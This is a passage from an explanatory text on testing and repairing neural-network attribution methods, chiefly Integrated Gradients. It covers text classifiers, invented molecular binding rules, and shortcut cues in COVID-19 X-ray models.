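A model can also fail on an altered input because the input is unlike its training data, even if the removed feature didn't matter. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of each photograph's pixels with a constant value. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the useful information was therefore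 still there, and the original network had failed largely because it had never been trained on such images.

Hooker and colleagues therefore propose judging attribution methods by removing the highest-scoring pixels, retraining the model, and measuring how far accuracy falls. On this test IG did no better than a random ranking. This result counts against IG, but neighbouring pixels often carry the same information, so a retrained network may not need the ones removed. Retraining also produces a different model, so it can show whether the data still contain enough information without a ruler, but not whether the model a hospital already uses relies on one.

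For text, the alternative is to write edits that read naturally. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) deleted high-scoring words from film-review sentences, and a small classifier changed its prediction 17.6 per cent of the time. After automatic checks discarded edits that changed the meaning or read badly, only 1.7 per cent of deletions still counted as failures. Even that may be too high, because in a sample that people also judged, the checks passed 37.5 per cent of plain deletions but people accepted only 19 per cent as fluent and faithful to the original label. People accepted 74 per cent of rewrites by a language model.

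The choice of edit can even reverse the result. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attributions for seven language models by keeping the top-scoring fifth of the words and changing the rest. They either deleted the other words or replaced them with words from other examples, then measured how much of the original prediction survived:

$$\frac{s(\text{edited})-s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{original})-s(\text{empty})},$$

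where $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty input 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so 79 per cent of the signal survives. With replacement words in the gaps the score is 0.61, and only 39 per cent survives.

Basu and Chakraborty compared each selection with 50 random ones of the same size, because a high percentage means little if any two words would do as well. For Llama 3.2 on a task about pairs of sentences, words chosen by an attribution method based on the model's attention weights beat the random selections 86.4 per cent of the time with deletion and 42.6 per cent with replacement. A gradient method scored about 83 per cent either way on the same model and task. Switching the type of edit moved five of the attention method's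 28 comparisons across the pair's 55 per cent threshold for positive evidence. Neither type was consistently stricter, since replacement usually gave higher figures on long film reviews.

They did not test IG, but *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) did and found a similar dependence. Its rankings of attribution methods agreed across programs that write natural edits, but differed when words were replaced in other ways. A developer should therefore make each edit in at least two ways, and treat the suspicion as unresolved if the results disagree.

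### UNMASK: testing suspected cues automatically

UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava used to confirm nine of ten suspected cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, automates such tests for text classifiers. It works in five stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation.
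2. Software removes faulty and duplicate rules, then keeps those that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another. For the sentence-pair dataset MNLI, this cut 625 proposals to ten.
3. The software takes examples where the cue is present but points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the right answer. Running the rule again confirms that the cue is gone, and a different language model checks the answer.
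5. A cue counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by a large enough and statistically significant amount.

Removing shared words had the largest effect. When the two sentences had more than two words in common, rewriting them to remove the overlap lowered the classifier's probability of "entailment" (the first sentence implies the second) by 15 points on average. Removing negations lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points.

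One cue pairs "always" or a similar word in the first sentence with "never" or a similar word in the second. It was the cue most strongly correlated with a label in the data, but the only one that failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. But removing this cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as removing negations. The cue occurs in only about 1 per cent of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance.

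In their audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the right answer. Rewriting a sentence inevitably changes more than the cue, and the system removed cues together when they occurred together. The measured effects are therefore upper limits for each cue. The sentiment results are a rough control. Rewrites there moved the average probability by less than one point, so rewriting alone doesn't always disturb a classifier.

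Unlike UNMASK, the procedure in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) uses attributions. It collects the words most important to a model, compares them across datasets, and then changes words to separate spurious cues from genuine ones. The later steps are necessary because both spurious and genuine cues can have high scores. Ravuru and Srivastava object that comparing datasets works only if at least one of them lacks the cue, which is unlikely when the datasets were collected in similar ways.

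### Finding the same faults without attributions

If the changed inputs provide the proof, a developer might skip attributions and start with them. CheckList, a testing method from Ribeiro and colleagues, does this. Testers list abilities the model should have, such as handling negation or ignoring people's names, and write three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with obvious answers.
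- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the prediction the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction.

Templates turn one idea into hundreds of examples. The second and third types compare a model's predictions before and after a change, so they also work on unlabelled inputs from users.

Without using attributions, CheckList found wrong model logic that validation data had missed. BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified over 91 per cent of the validation sentences containing negation, but often failed on simple ones such as "This aircraft is not private." CheckList also found that a model that answers questions about a passage was using people's sex as a spurious cue. Given "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, the model wrongly picked the man 89.1 per cent of the time. With the sexes reversed,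 it failed 3.2 per cent of the time.

In a two-hour study with 18 practitioners, those working without guidance found an average of 2.2 significant bugs each. Those with CheckList's list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had its templates found 6.2. A Microsoft team found many new bugs in its heavily tested sentiment product in about five hours.

Contrast sets are another alternative. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts on ten datasets to edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that change the right answer. For example, a caption saying that two dogs face each other might be changed to say that two cats do. A model passes a set only if it gets every version right. For many of the datasets, writing roughly 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work. Leading models scored up to 25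 per cent lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests.

Gardner and colleagues wrote the edits without consulting a model, because edits aimed at one model's weaknesses give a biased picture of other models. This is a good reason not to build a shared benchmark from attributions, but it matters less to a developer who wants to find the weaknesses of one model. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't prove that a model has none, which is also true of every test in this section.

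Attributions help by suggesting where to look. CheckList depends on a tester thinking of what to test, such as negation or gender, and a tester might never think to put "in not many words" before a question. The 2018 control phrases lowered accuracy less, which is some evidence that the attributions pointed to the right words. But CheckList works on commercial models that provide only predictions, while IG needs the model's gradients.

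### How much effort attributions save

Chen and Besenk measured how much attributions reduce the number of edits needed to find a failure. Using four classifiers and three datasets, they had a language model reword or remove either the word with the highest attribution or a random word. An edit counted as a failure if it changed the prediction and passed the automatic checks. Editing the word with the highest attribution produced a failure in 4.63 per cent of cases (about one in 22), compared with 3.91 per cent (about one in 26) for a random word.

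The gain was clearest on longer text. The rates were 7.1 and 5.9 per cent for software issue reports, and 2.4 and 2.2 per cent for short film-review sentences. Attributions made no clear difference when the language model inserted misleading words.

The paper's abstract reports 2.3 times as many failures as simpler methods found, but most of this gain comes from the better-written edits. The same language model with randomly chosen words would have found about 2.0 times as many. For attribution, Chen and Besenk chose occlusion, which masks one word at a time and measures the change, over IG because it found more failures on every model. These tests covered only edits that should leave the answer unchanged, so they don't show whether attributions help to find neglected words.

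Studies with people are not much more encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 participants relied mainly on the predictions to judge whether models were defective, even when they also had attributions. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), people tried to find cues planted in film reviews. Those given a list of influential training examples instead of highlighted words spent the least time, mostly because they gave up early. Time saved is therefore a poor measure unless people also find the fault.

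### Repairing a confirmed fault

After confirming a fault, the first step is to add the missing cases to the held-out data and report accuracy on them separately, because a rare kind of input barely affects average accuracy. Some of these cases should be kept out of the repair and used to test it afterwards.

One way to repair the model is to rebalance its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava reused their rules to sort training examples by label and by whether a cue was present, made the groups equal in size, and retrained only the last layer. They tried this on a toxic-comment classifier that had learned to treat mentions of race or religion as signs of toxicity. The test data divide comments by label and by the group they mention. Accuracy on the division where the model did worst rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, about what an earlier method achieved with groups that people had to label.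 Average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 per cent.

The confirmation step also mattered for the repair. Rebalancing film reviews by sentiment words that had failed the causal test barely changed accuracy. No repair method was best on every task. The one that worked for toxic comments did no better on sentence pairs than ordinary training did.

A developer can also change the model's weights directly. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use IG to decide which layer of an image network to change. Their method needs a pair of images, one with the cue ($\tilde{x}$) and a clean copy without it ($x$):

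1. Compute IG for the features in every layer, using the image with the cue as the baseline and the clean copy as the input. By completeness, the scores in each layer sum to the same total, $f(x)-f(\tilde{x})$, which makes the layers comparable.
2. Weight the scores by how the planned edit would affect each layer, and pick the layer with the largest result.
3. Adjust that layer's weights so that it responds to the image with the cue as it does to the clean one.
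4. Repeat until the two outputs are close enough, or until overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit.

They tried it on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appear beside some of the harmless lesions.

| Network | Overall accuracy (%) | Without patches (%) | With patches (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuned on 20 clean images | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
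| Last layer edited, 10 clean images | 79.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Layer chosen with IG, 10 clean images | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

The repair nearly removed the advantage that patches gave, but the network's accuracy on lesions without patches stayed around 61 per cent. The method also requires someone to know the cue already and make a clean copy by hand, so it can only follow a confirmed suspicion.

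The retest should use new edits, since a repair may fix only the cases it was based on. Yang and colleagues planted a small trigger pattern in training images so that a network would misclassify any image containing it. They then repaired the network using one image with the trigger in the bottom-right corner. The trigger's success rate fell from over 99 per cent to 6.4 per cent in that corner and to about 9 per cent in three other positions, so the repair mostly carried over. The retest should also cover abilities that worked before, because a repair can damage them, as Qi and Wang found with questions about absent objects.

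### Training a model to have better attributions

Another possible repair is to add a penalty during training whenever a suspicious feature gets a high attribution score. The attributions then improve, but they are no longer an independent check, because training has selected the model partly for low scores on that feature. The model's output may still depend on the feature even when its score is low.

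The ruler example shows how this could happen. Let $x_1$ be the lesion and $x_2$ the ruler, as before, and consider the model

$$F(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2(1-x_1)(1-3x_1).$$

Its output is 0 for $(0,0)$ and 1 for $(1,1)$, so it fits the training data. On the line between them, the gradient for the ruler is $1-4\alpha+3\alpha^2$, which averages exactly zero. IG therefore gives $(1,0)$ at $(1,1)$, the same as for the model that uses only the lesion, and a penalty on the ruler's score would be zero. Yet the output for a ruler on healthy skin is 1. Ordinary training might never produce this function, but the penalty does not favor the lesion-only model over it.

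Experiments also suggest that better-looking attributions are a poor guide to whether a model has improved. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained image networks with masks marking the regions that experts considered important. The networks did better on shifted data, but their performance was not strongly related to how far their attributions had moved towards those regions. Yang and colleagues tested an IG-based training penalty on images of digits with an irrelevant patch attached. The penalty lowered their measure of reliance on the patch only from 3.60 to 3.42, and accuracy fell from 99.2 to 94.1 per cent. Editing the weights with one clean image lowered the measure to 2.42 and left accuracy at 99.0 per cent.

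A developer who does train on attributions should test the resulting model on changed inputs that were not used in training. For the model above, one photograph of a ruler on healthy skin is enough to expose the fault.

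## Molecules: comparing attributions with a known rule

Attributions are harder to check for molecules than for a question like "how symmetrical are the white bricks", where anyone can see that the answer should depend on "symmetrical" and a low score for that word stands out. Researchers train neural networks to predict which molecules will bind (attach) to a protein, but they often don't know which parts of a molecule cause the binding, and many hope to learn this from the network. If an attribution highlights an unexpected atom, it could be a discovery or a sign of wrong logic.

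In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by inventing the binding rules themselves. They labelled real molecules by each rule, trained networks on the labels, and used IG to check whether the networks had learned the rule.

### Sixteen invented rules

The team wrote 16 rules using ten functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms that occur in many molecules. One rule is "primary amine and ether and phenyl". A primary amine is a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens, an ether is an oxygen atom between two carbons, and a phenyl group is a ring of six carbons. Under this rule, a molecule counts as binding only if it contains all three. Other rules use "or" and "no", and the longest involve four groups.

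The molecules came from Zinc, a public database of compounds. For each rule, the team sampled 1,200 molecules for every combination of groups present and absent. A rule with three groups has eight combinations and therefore 9,600 molecules, of which about a tenth were held out.

This balancing closes the most obvious coverage gaps. For example, the data include many molecules with an amine and an ether but no phenyl, which a network that ignored phenyl couldn't distinguish from molecules that satisfy the rule. These molecules make up one of the seven combinations that fail the rule, so such a network would have a model AUC of only 6.5/7, or about 0.93, even if it were otherwise perfect. But the balancing covers only the groups in the rule, so other features can still accompany them, such as a particular ring or a chain that often links two of these groups.

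The team trained a graph convolution network and a message-passing network on each dataset. Both take descriptions of atoms and pairs of atoms as input, combine information from different atoms over several layers, and output a probability of binding.

The IG baseline was an input of zeros. To make the networks' output for it neutral, the team added it to the training data, labelled as binding half the time and as not binding the other half, and the networks learned to output 0.5 for it. By completeness, the scores for a molecule with an output of 0.97 then sum to 0.47. A developer checking a finished model would have to retrain it to make the baseline neutral in this way.

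### How attribution AUC works

IG gives scores to atoms and to pairs of atoms. McCloskey and colleagues split each pair's score equally between its two atoms, so that every atom has one total. If the network has learned the rule, the atoms in the rule's groups should have higher totals than the rest. Attribution AUC measures how far this is true for one molecule:

$$\text{attribution AUC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{rule}}\;\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{rule}}\mathbf{1}[a_i>a_j].$$

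Here $a_i$ is the score of atom $i$, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of atoms inside and outside the rule's groups. The formula gives the share of all pairs of one inside atom and one outside atom in which the inside atom has the higher score, with ties counting as half.

In one molecule from the dataset for the rule "phenyl", the six ring atoms had scores of 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07. The highest scores outside the ring were 0.03 and 0.02, so the attribution AUC was 1.0. An outside atom with a score of 0.08 would have ranked above one ring atom and lowered the AUC slightly. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the fourfold difference among the ring atoms did not lower it, although they count equally under the rule.

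For groups that must be absent, the team reverses the sign of every score before ranking, because these atoms should lower the output. If a rule requires some groups and forbids others, they average the two results. An "or" rule, or a molecule with two phenyl groups, has several correct answers, so they compare the scores with each one and keep the highest attribution AUC. This avoids penalizing the network for highlighting only one correct answer, but random scores would also average somewhat more than 0.5 on such molecules.

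The table gives averages over the held-out molecules for seven of the rules. The figures are from a preprint of the same work, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018).

| Rule | Graph convolution, model AUC | Graph convolution, attribution AUC | Message passing, model AUC | Message passing, attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
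| no primary amine | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| fluoride and alcohol and no alkene | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

For the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", the graph convolution network separated binding from non-binding molecules almost perfectly, with a model AUC of 0.995. Its attribution AUC was only 0.70, so on average the attributions ranked atoms in the wrong order in about three in ten comparisons. Attribution AUC was generally lower for more complicated rules.

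### A poor attribution or a poor model

A high model AUC with a low attribution AUC could mean that the network learned something other than the rule, or that it learned the rule and IG describes it badly. To decide between these explanations, McCloskey and colleagues picked molecules that a network classified correctly but with misplaced attributions. They then made small changes to these molecules, guided by the atoms with unexpected scores.

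One molecule satisfied the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", and the network gave it a probability of 0.97. Several atoms in other rings had high scores. The researchers changed those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine, and the probability fell to 0.20, although the new molecule still satisfied the rule. In a molecule for the last rule in the table, the misplaced score was on the carbon of a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). When they changed the double bond to a single bond, the probability fell from 0.97 to 0.018, although this molecule also still satisfied its rule.

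They found at least one edit of this kind for every rule without a high attribution AUC, and concluded that the networks had not learned those rules. The conclusion holds even if the attributions are wrong, because a network that had learned the rule would have classified the edited molecules correctly.

McCloskey and colleagues also argue that the successful edits confirm that the attributions are faithful, which they otherwise assume. The evidence for this is weaker because neither edit changes only the highlighted atoms. The first also moves the amine further from the rings, which alone might have caused the network to fail. In the second, an oxygen with a single bond to carbon would normally gain a hydrogen and become an alcohol, which is one of the groups in the rule. The molecule could then satisfy the rule only through its primary amine, so the network may have failed because it mishandled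 the "or", not because it relied on the carbonyl.

The paper also doesn't compare guided edits with unguided ones. The team found the failures by manually inspecting a few edits to a few molecules, and the paper doesn't report how many edits had no effect or whether changing low-scoring atoms would have caused failures just as often. A network with fragile logic might fail after many kinds of edit. When Chen and Besenk compared the two approaches on text, edits guided by attributions caused only slightly more failures than random ones.

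McCloskey and colleagues acknowledge that attributions leave out how features interact. An "and" rule is entirely an interaction, but this alone need not lower attribution AUC. In the skin-cancer example, the "both" model gives the lesion and the ruler equal scores, which would count as correct under a measure that checks whether both rank above everything else.

Attributions are harder to judge for molecules that fail the rule. The average includes these molecules, and there are many of them for a three-group rule. If a molecule has an amine and an ether but no phenyl, the output should be near zero because the phenyl is missing. It isn't obvious that the amine and ether atoms should then have the highest scores, as attribution AUC requires. Some of the decline for complicated rules may therefore come from the measure.

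### A held-out set 5,000 times larger

The edits revealed faults that the held-out data had missed, but not how common those faults were. To check more broadly, McCloskey and colleagues took every held-out molecule and added or removed an atom or a bond in nearly every way that the rules of chemical bonding allow, then did the same to the resulting molecules. The new set, Zinc+2, contains molecules within two edits of the originals and is about 5,000 times larger than the held-out set. For a three-group rule, it has nearly five million molecules.

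Model AUC was lower on Zinc+2 than on the original held-out data for almost every rule, usually by a small amount but substantially for some rules. The two kinds of network had performed about equally on the original data for 15 of the 16 rules, so a developer comparing validation scores would have had no reason to prefer either. On Zinc+2, however, their performance differed.

McCloskey and colleagues take the drops as evidence that the original held-out sets were biased despite the balancing. But Zinc+2 is also a harder test by design. Removing one atom from a phenyl ring destroys the group, so many of the new molecules differ from a correctly classified one by a single atom and have the opposite label. Chemists might never make many of these molecules. The lower scores show that the networks had not learned the rules exactly, but they don't measure how often the networks would fail on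 molecules that someone wants to test.

Testing on Zinc+2 reveals the same kind of fault as the attributions, without computing a gradient. It is practical here because software can easily apply an invented rule to millions of molecules. For a real protein, each label would require a laboratory experiment, so a method that suggested a few molecules worth testing would be far more useful. McCloskey and colleagues say that attributions make even rare failures easy to find. They could have used Zinc+2 to check this by comparing the failure rate for edits to misattributed atoms with the rate for all edits, but the paper doesn't report these rates.

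### Testing a hypothesis on real data

With a real protein, nobody has a known rule to compare the attributions with. McCloskey and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the available data could teach a network a rule that chemists already suspect:

1. Write the suspected binding mechanism as a rule about which groups must be present or absent.
2. Discard the real labels and relabel the same molecules by this rule.
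3. Train the network on the new labels.
4. Compute its attributions and its attribution AUC.
5. If the attributions miss the rule, simplify the network, constrain its training or add data.

One test used the ADRB2 protein data from DUD-E, a public collection of molecules for testing binding predictions. The suspected mechanism was a benzene ring together with a two-carbon chain attached to a positively charged nitrogen. There were 934 positive molecules and 14,290 negative ones. The network's model AUC on held-out data was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11.

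A result so far below 0.5 means that the atoms in the rule mostly ranked below the others. The rule involves nine atoms: six in the ring, two in the chain and the nitrogen. If the nitrogen ranked above every atom outside the rule and the other eight ranked below them, the attribution AUC would be 1/9, or about 0.11. This fits the researchers' observation that the attributions consistently highlighted only the nitrogen and its hydrogens. When they altered a molecule so that it broke the rule, the network's predicted probability of binding fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

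The team balanced positive and negative examples when training on this dataset, but not the combinations of groups. Presumably few of the molecules had the charged nitrogen and its chain without the ring, in which case the network could ignore the ring and still be right every time. The skin-cancer example had the same coverage gap, since no photograph showed a ruler without a lesion.

The test evaluates a dataset and a type of network, not the model in use, which was trained on the real labels. If a network fails the test, it could reach high accuracy on the real labels without learning the suspected mechanism, even if that mechanism is correct. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model has learned the mechanism. A pass is less informative, because a network that can learn a rule from invented labels may still learn something else from the real ones.

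*Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) tried the advice to constrain training. Its penalties raised attribution AUC for some combinations of task and network, and one pair of penalties did not significantly lower it for any combination.

### Why the data teach the wrong rule

Sundar and Colwell looked for properties of the data that cause misplaced attributions. In *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020), they trained simpler models on fingerprints, which are lists of 2,048 ones and zeros recording the fragments in a molecule. Each of their four invented rules required three groups. One of the models, a random forest, has no gradients, so IG can't explain it. They instead used a method that looks for a set of fragments sufficient to keep the model's output almost unchanged.

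Many of the models had a very high model AUC, but their attributions often matched the rule poorly. The errors were of two kinds:

- **Missed groups.** One rule required benzene, but benzene was not among the 20 features most strongly correlated with binding, presumably because many non-binding molecules contain it too. Adding non-binding molecules with some of the required groups reduced this kind of error.
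- **Extra groups.** The attributions often included ethers, which no part of that rule required. In Zinc as a whole, ethers tend to occur together with benzene and alkynes, which the rule did require. Adding non-binding molecules did not remove this problem.

These results help explain why balancing was not enough in the 2019 study. Balancing supplied many molecules with only some of the required groups, but it could not remove correlations with groups outside the rule. Sundar and Colwell also found that when they corrected for how often fragments occur together in Zinc, the strongest remaining correlations were between the three groups in the rule. So for an invented rule, a statistical analysis of the data could separate the real cause from the spurious cues without examining any model.

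In *Exploring the ability of machine learning-based virtual screening models*, Hadfield, Scantlebury and Deane (2023) extended the approach to rules about positions in space. They surrounded each molecule with an artificial protein made of scattered points. A molecule binds if one of its atoms is within 4 ångströms of a point of a matching type. The correct label therefore depends on both the molecule and the protein.

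For some datasets, they took molecules from DUD-E and generated artificial proteins until the invented rule agreed with each molecule's real label. A model given no information about the protein, and trained on equal numbers of binding and non-binding molecules, was right 98 to 99 per cent of the time. It should have done no better than chance, but the binding molecules in DUD-E differ from the others in ways that have nothing to do with the protein. On molecules without this bias, the same kind of model scored 52 per cent.

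Hadfield and colleagues scored atoms by masking them one at a time. They computed attribution AUC from the number of swaps needed to correct the ranking, which gives the same value as comparing pairs. A network that did receive the protein had an attribution AUC of 0.85 after training on the unbiased molecules and between 0.61 and 0.84 after training on five DUD-E sets. Training on molecules from a third source, which had less bias, gave values from 0.70 to 0.93. Biased data therefore made the rule harder for the network to learn in most cases, but not all.

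### Judging the method instead of the model

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) also used known rules to compare attribution methods in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021) found that IG and a simpler method, which multiplies the input by its gradient, generally did best on tasks that included finding rings and known toxic fragments.

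In these comparisons, a low attribution AUC counts as evidence against the attribution method. This assumes that the network uses the rule, which researchers need to confirm with independent evidence. McCloskey and colleagues instead treat a low AUC as evidence against the model, which assumes that the attribution method works.

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, trained networks on 50,000 real molecules to recognise patterns such as a boron atom or a certain double ring. When they replaced the atoms in the pattern with carbon, the best network's F1 score, a measure of how well it finds the positive molecules, fell from 99.8 to 0 for boron and from 99.3 to 8.6 for the double ring. The network also recognised several of the patterns in randomly assembled molecules unlike any in its training data.

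IG had an average attribution AUC of 0.85 on molecules that contained the pattern. Attribution AUC is undefined for molecules without it, since no atoms should rank first. For these, Proszewska and colleagues checked whether any atom's score was an outlier compared with the others in the same molecule. On average, IG produced no outliers in only 39 per cent of these molecules, compared with 98 per cent for the best method. A developer who relied on IG might therefore suspect spurious cues in many molecules where the network had correctly predicted that the pattern was absent. But a network can treat particular atoms as evidence that a pattern is absent, so an outlier is not necessarily an error.

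The cleanest evidence comes from *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026), which sets the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one pattern of atoms. The networks made no mistakes on millions of molecules. Since their logic is known, a misplaced attribution must come from the attribution method.

IG did well on most of them. Its average attribution AUC was 0.999 with one version of the networks' final step and 0.971 with another. But for one pattern it ranked some atoms wrongly in about 15 per cent of molecules, even with the better version. The errors arise on the path from the baseline to the molecule, at the point where all the features are at about 97 per cent of their full values. The network is close to its decision threshold there, and an atom outside the pattern can raise the output. IG therefore attributes part of the output to that atom, even though it has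 no effect on the prediction for the complete molecule.

Matuszek and colleagues then built a second network for one of the other patterns, with extra layers that change no prediction for any real molecule. IG had ranked the atoms perfectly for the first network. For the second, it did so in only 7.6 per cent of molecules, although the average attribution AUC was still 0.97. So two models that behave identically in use can have different IG attributions. This is consistent with implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, because these two disagree on the partial molecules along the path.

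IG had more serious problems with a third design, which follows a more standard architecture and requires both a carbonyl group and a fluorine atom. The network classified a million test molecules without error, but IG did not rank the atoms perfectly in any molecule. IG consistently missed the carbonyl's oxygen, partly because this network represents oxygen by zeros, the same values as the baseline.

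That rule closely resembles "fluoride and carbonyl" in the 2019 study, which involves only three atoms if a molecule has one copy of each group. If the attributions missed the oxygen, the attribution AUC would fall from 1.0 to about 0.83 if the oxygen ranked in the middle of the other atoms, and to 0.67 if it ranked last. The trained networks scored 0.77 and 0.61, so an error in the attributions could account for much of the shortfall. McCloskey and colleagues' edits show that the networks were also wrong, but not how much this lowered the score. Matuszek and colleagues do not claim that the errors they found are common in trained networks.

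They also point out that a perfect attribution AUC means only that some cut-off separates the atoms in the rule from the rest. Someone studying a real protein doesn't know the rule, so can't find that cut-off.

One alternative is to compare attributions with the physical structure of the protein and the molecule bound to it. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* applied IG and three other methods to networks trained on real binding data. The methods often highlighted the same atoms, and these tended to be in direct contact with the protein. This makes the attributions chemically plausible, but doesn't prove that the networks relied on those atoms. All four methods use gradients, so they may share errors.

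## Can attributions reveal a cue nobody suspected?

In the experiments on molecules, researchers compared attributions with a rule they had invented or a mechanism that chemists already suspected. Someone checking a new model often has neither. When nobody has thought of the important cue, an attribution helps to find it only if a person looks at the highlighted features and notices that something is wrong. Researchers have found cues in real models this way, but experiments that plant cues to measure how well this works have been less encouraging.

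### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The positive examples were 408 X-rays that others had gathered from publications and websites. The negative examples came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly, in the held-out data as well as the training data.

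The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but they lost half of their performance (presumably measured as AUC above the chance level of 0.5) on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on their own held-out images and badly on the other dataset, although their positive and negative examples came from the same region. The gap remained with simpler networks, and when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team eventually audited hundreds of models, so one unlucky training run can't explain the result.

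The outside data showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause, so DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of IG that averages over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative training images. The scores were sometimes high in the lungs, where the disease is visible, but they were also high on arrows, other annotations, and laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that tell left from right. In some images the highest scores were at the edges of the picture or on the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to diagnose COVID-19.

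The team then trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into ones that resembled the positive source, and vice versa. These networks changed lung opacity, as real disease would, but they also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. This method can reveal differences that a heatmap misses, but because it changes several things at once, it can't show which change affected the classification.

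Editing one feature at a time gave the most direct evidence. In one pair of X-rays, putting the positive image's marker on the negative image raised the log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Putting the negative image's marker on the positive image lowered its log odds by 5.63. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's output as much, and only four raised the negative image's output more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tend to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

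This may not count as finding an unsuspected cue. The team already suspected a problem with how the datasets had been put together, and an earlier study had found that pneumonia models can learn from text on X-rays. Averaging the images from each source also shows, without any model, that the markers and borders differ. The attributions helped by suggesting which of these differences the networks were using.

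Attributions were also useful because a test on outside data can miss a cue that is present in both the original and the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the chest, about as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could rely on it and still pass the outside test.

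*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) describes a similar case. Three published COVID-19 networks did much worse on outside data, and clinicians reviewed 500 heatmaps of their predictions on the original test set. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which uses the activity and gradients of a late layer to highlight broad regions of an image. They often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy lung areas typical of the disease, including in an image that one network correctly classified with a probability of 0.94. A clinician can tell from this that the logic is probably wrong, but "bones" doesn't fully describe the cue.

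### Grouping thousands of attributions

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give a clearer example of an unsuspected cue. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, an alternative to IG, to examine two image classifiers that had excellent test accuracy on horse photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used image dataset. The highest relevance scores were on the horse and rider for one classifier, a deep neural network, but in the lower left corner for the other, an older type of classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs have a line of text in that corner naming their source.

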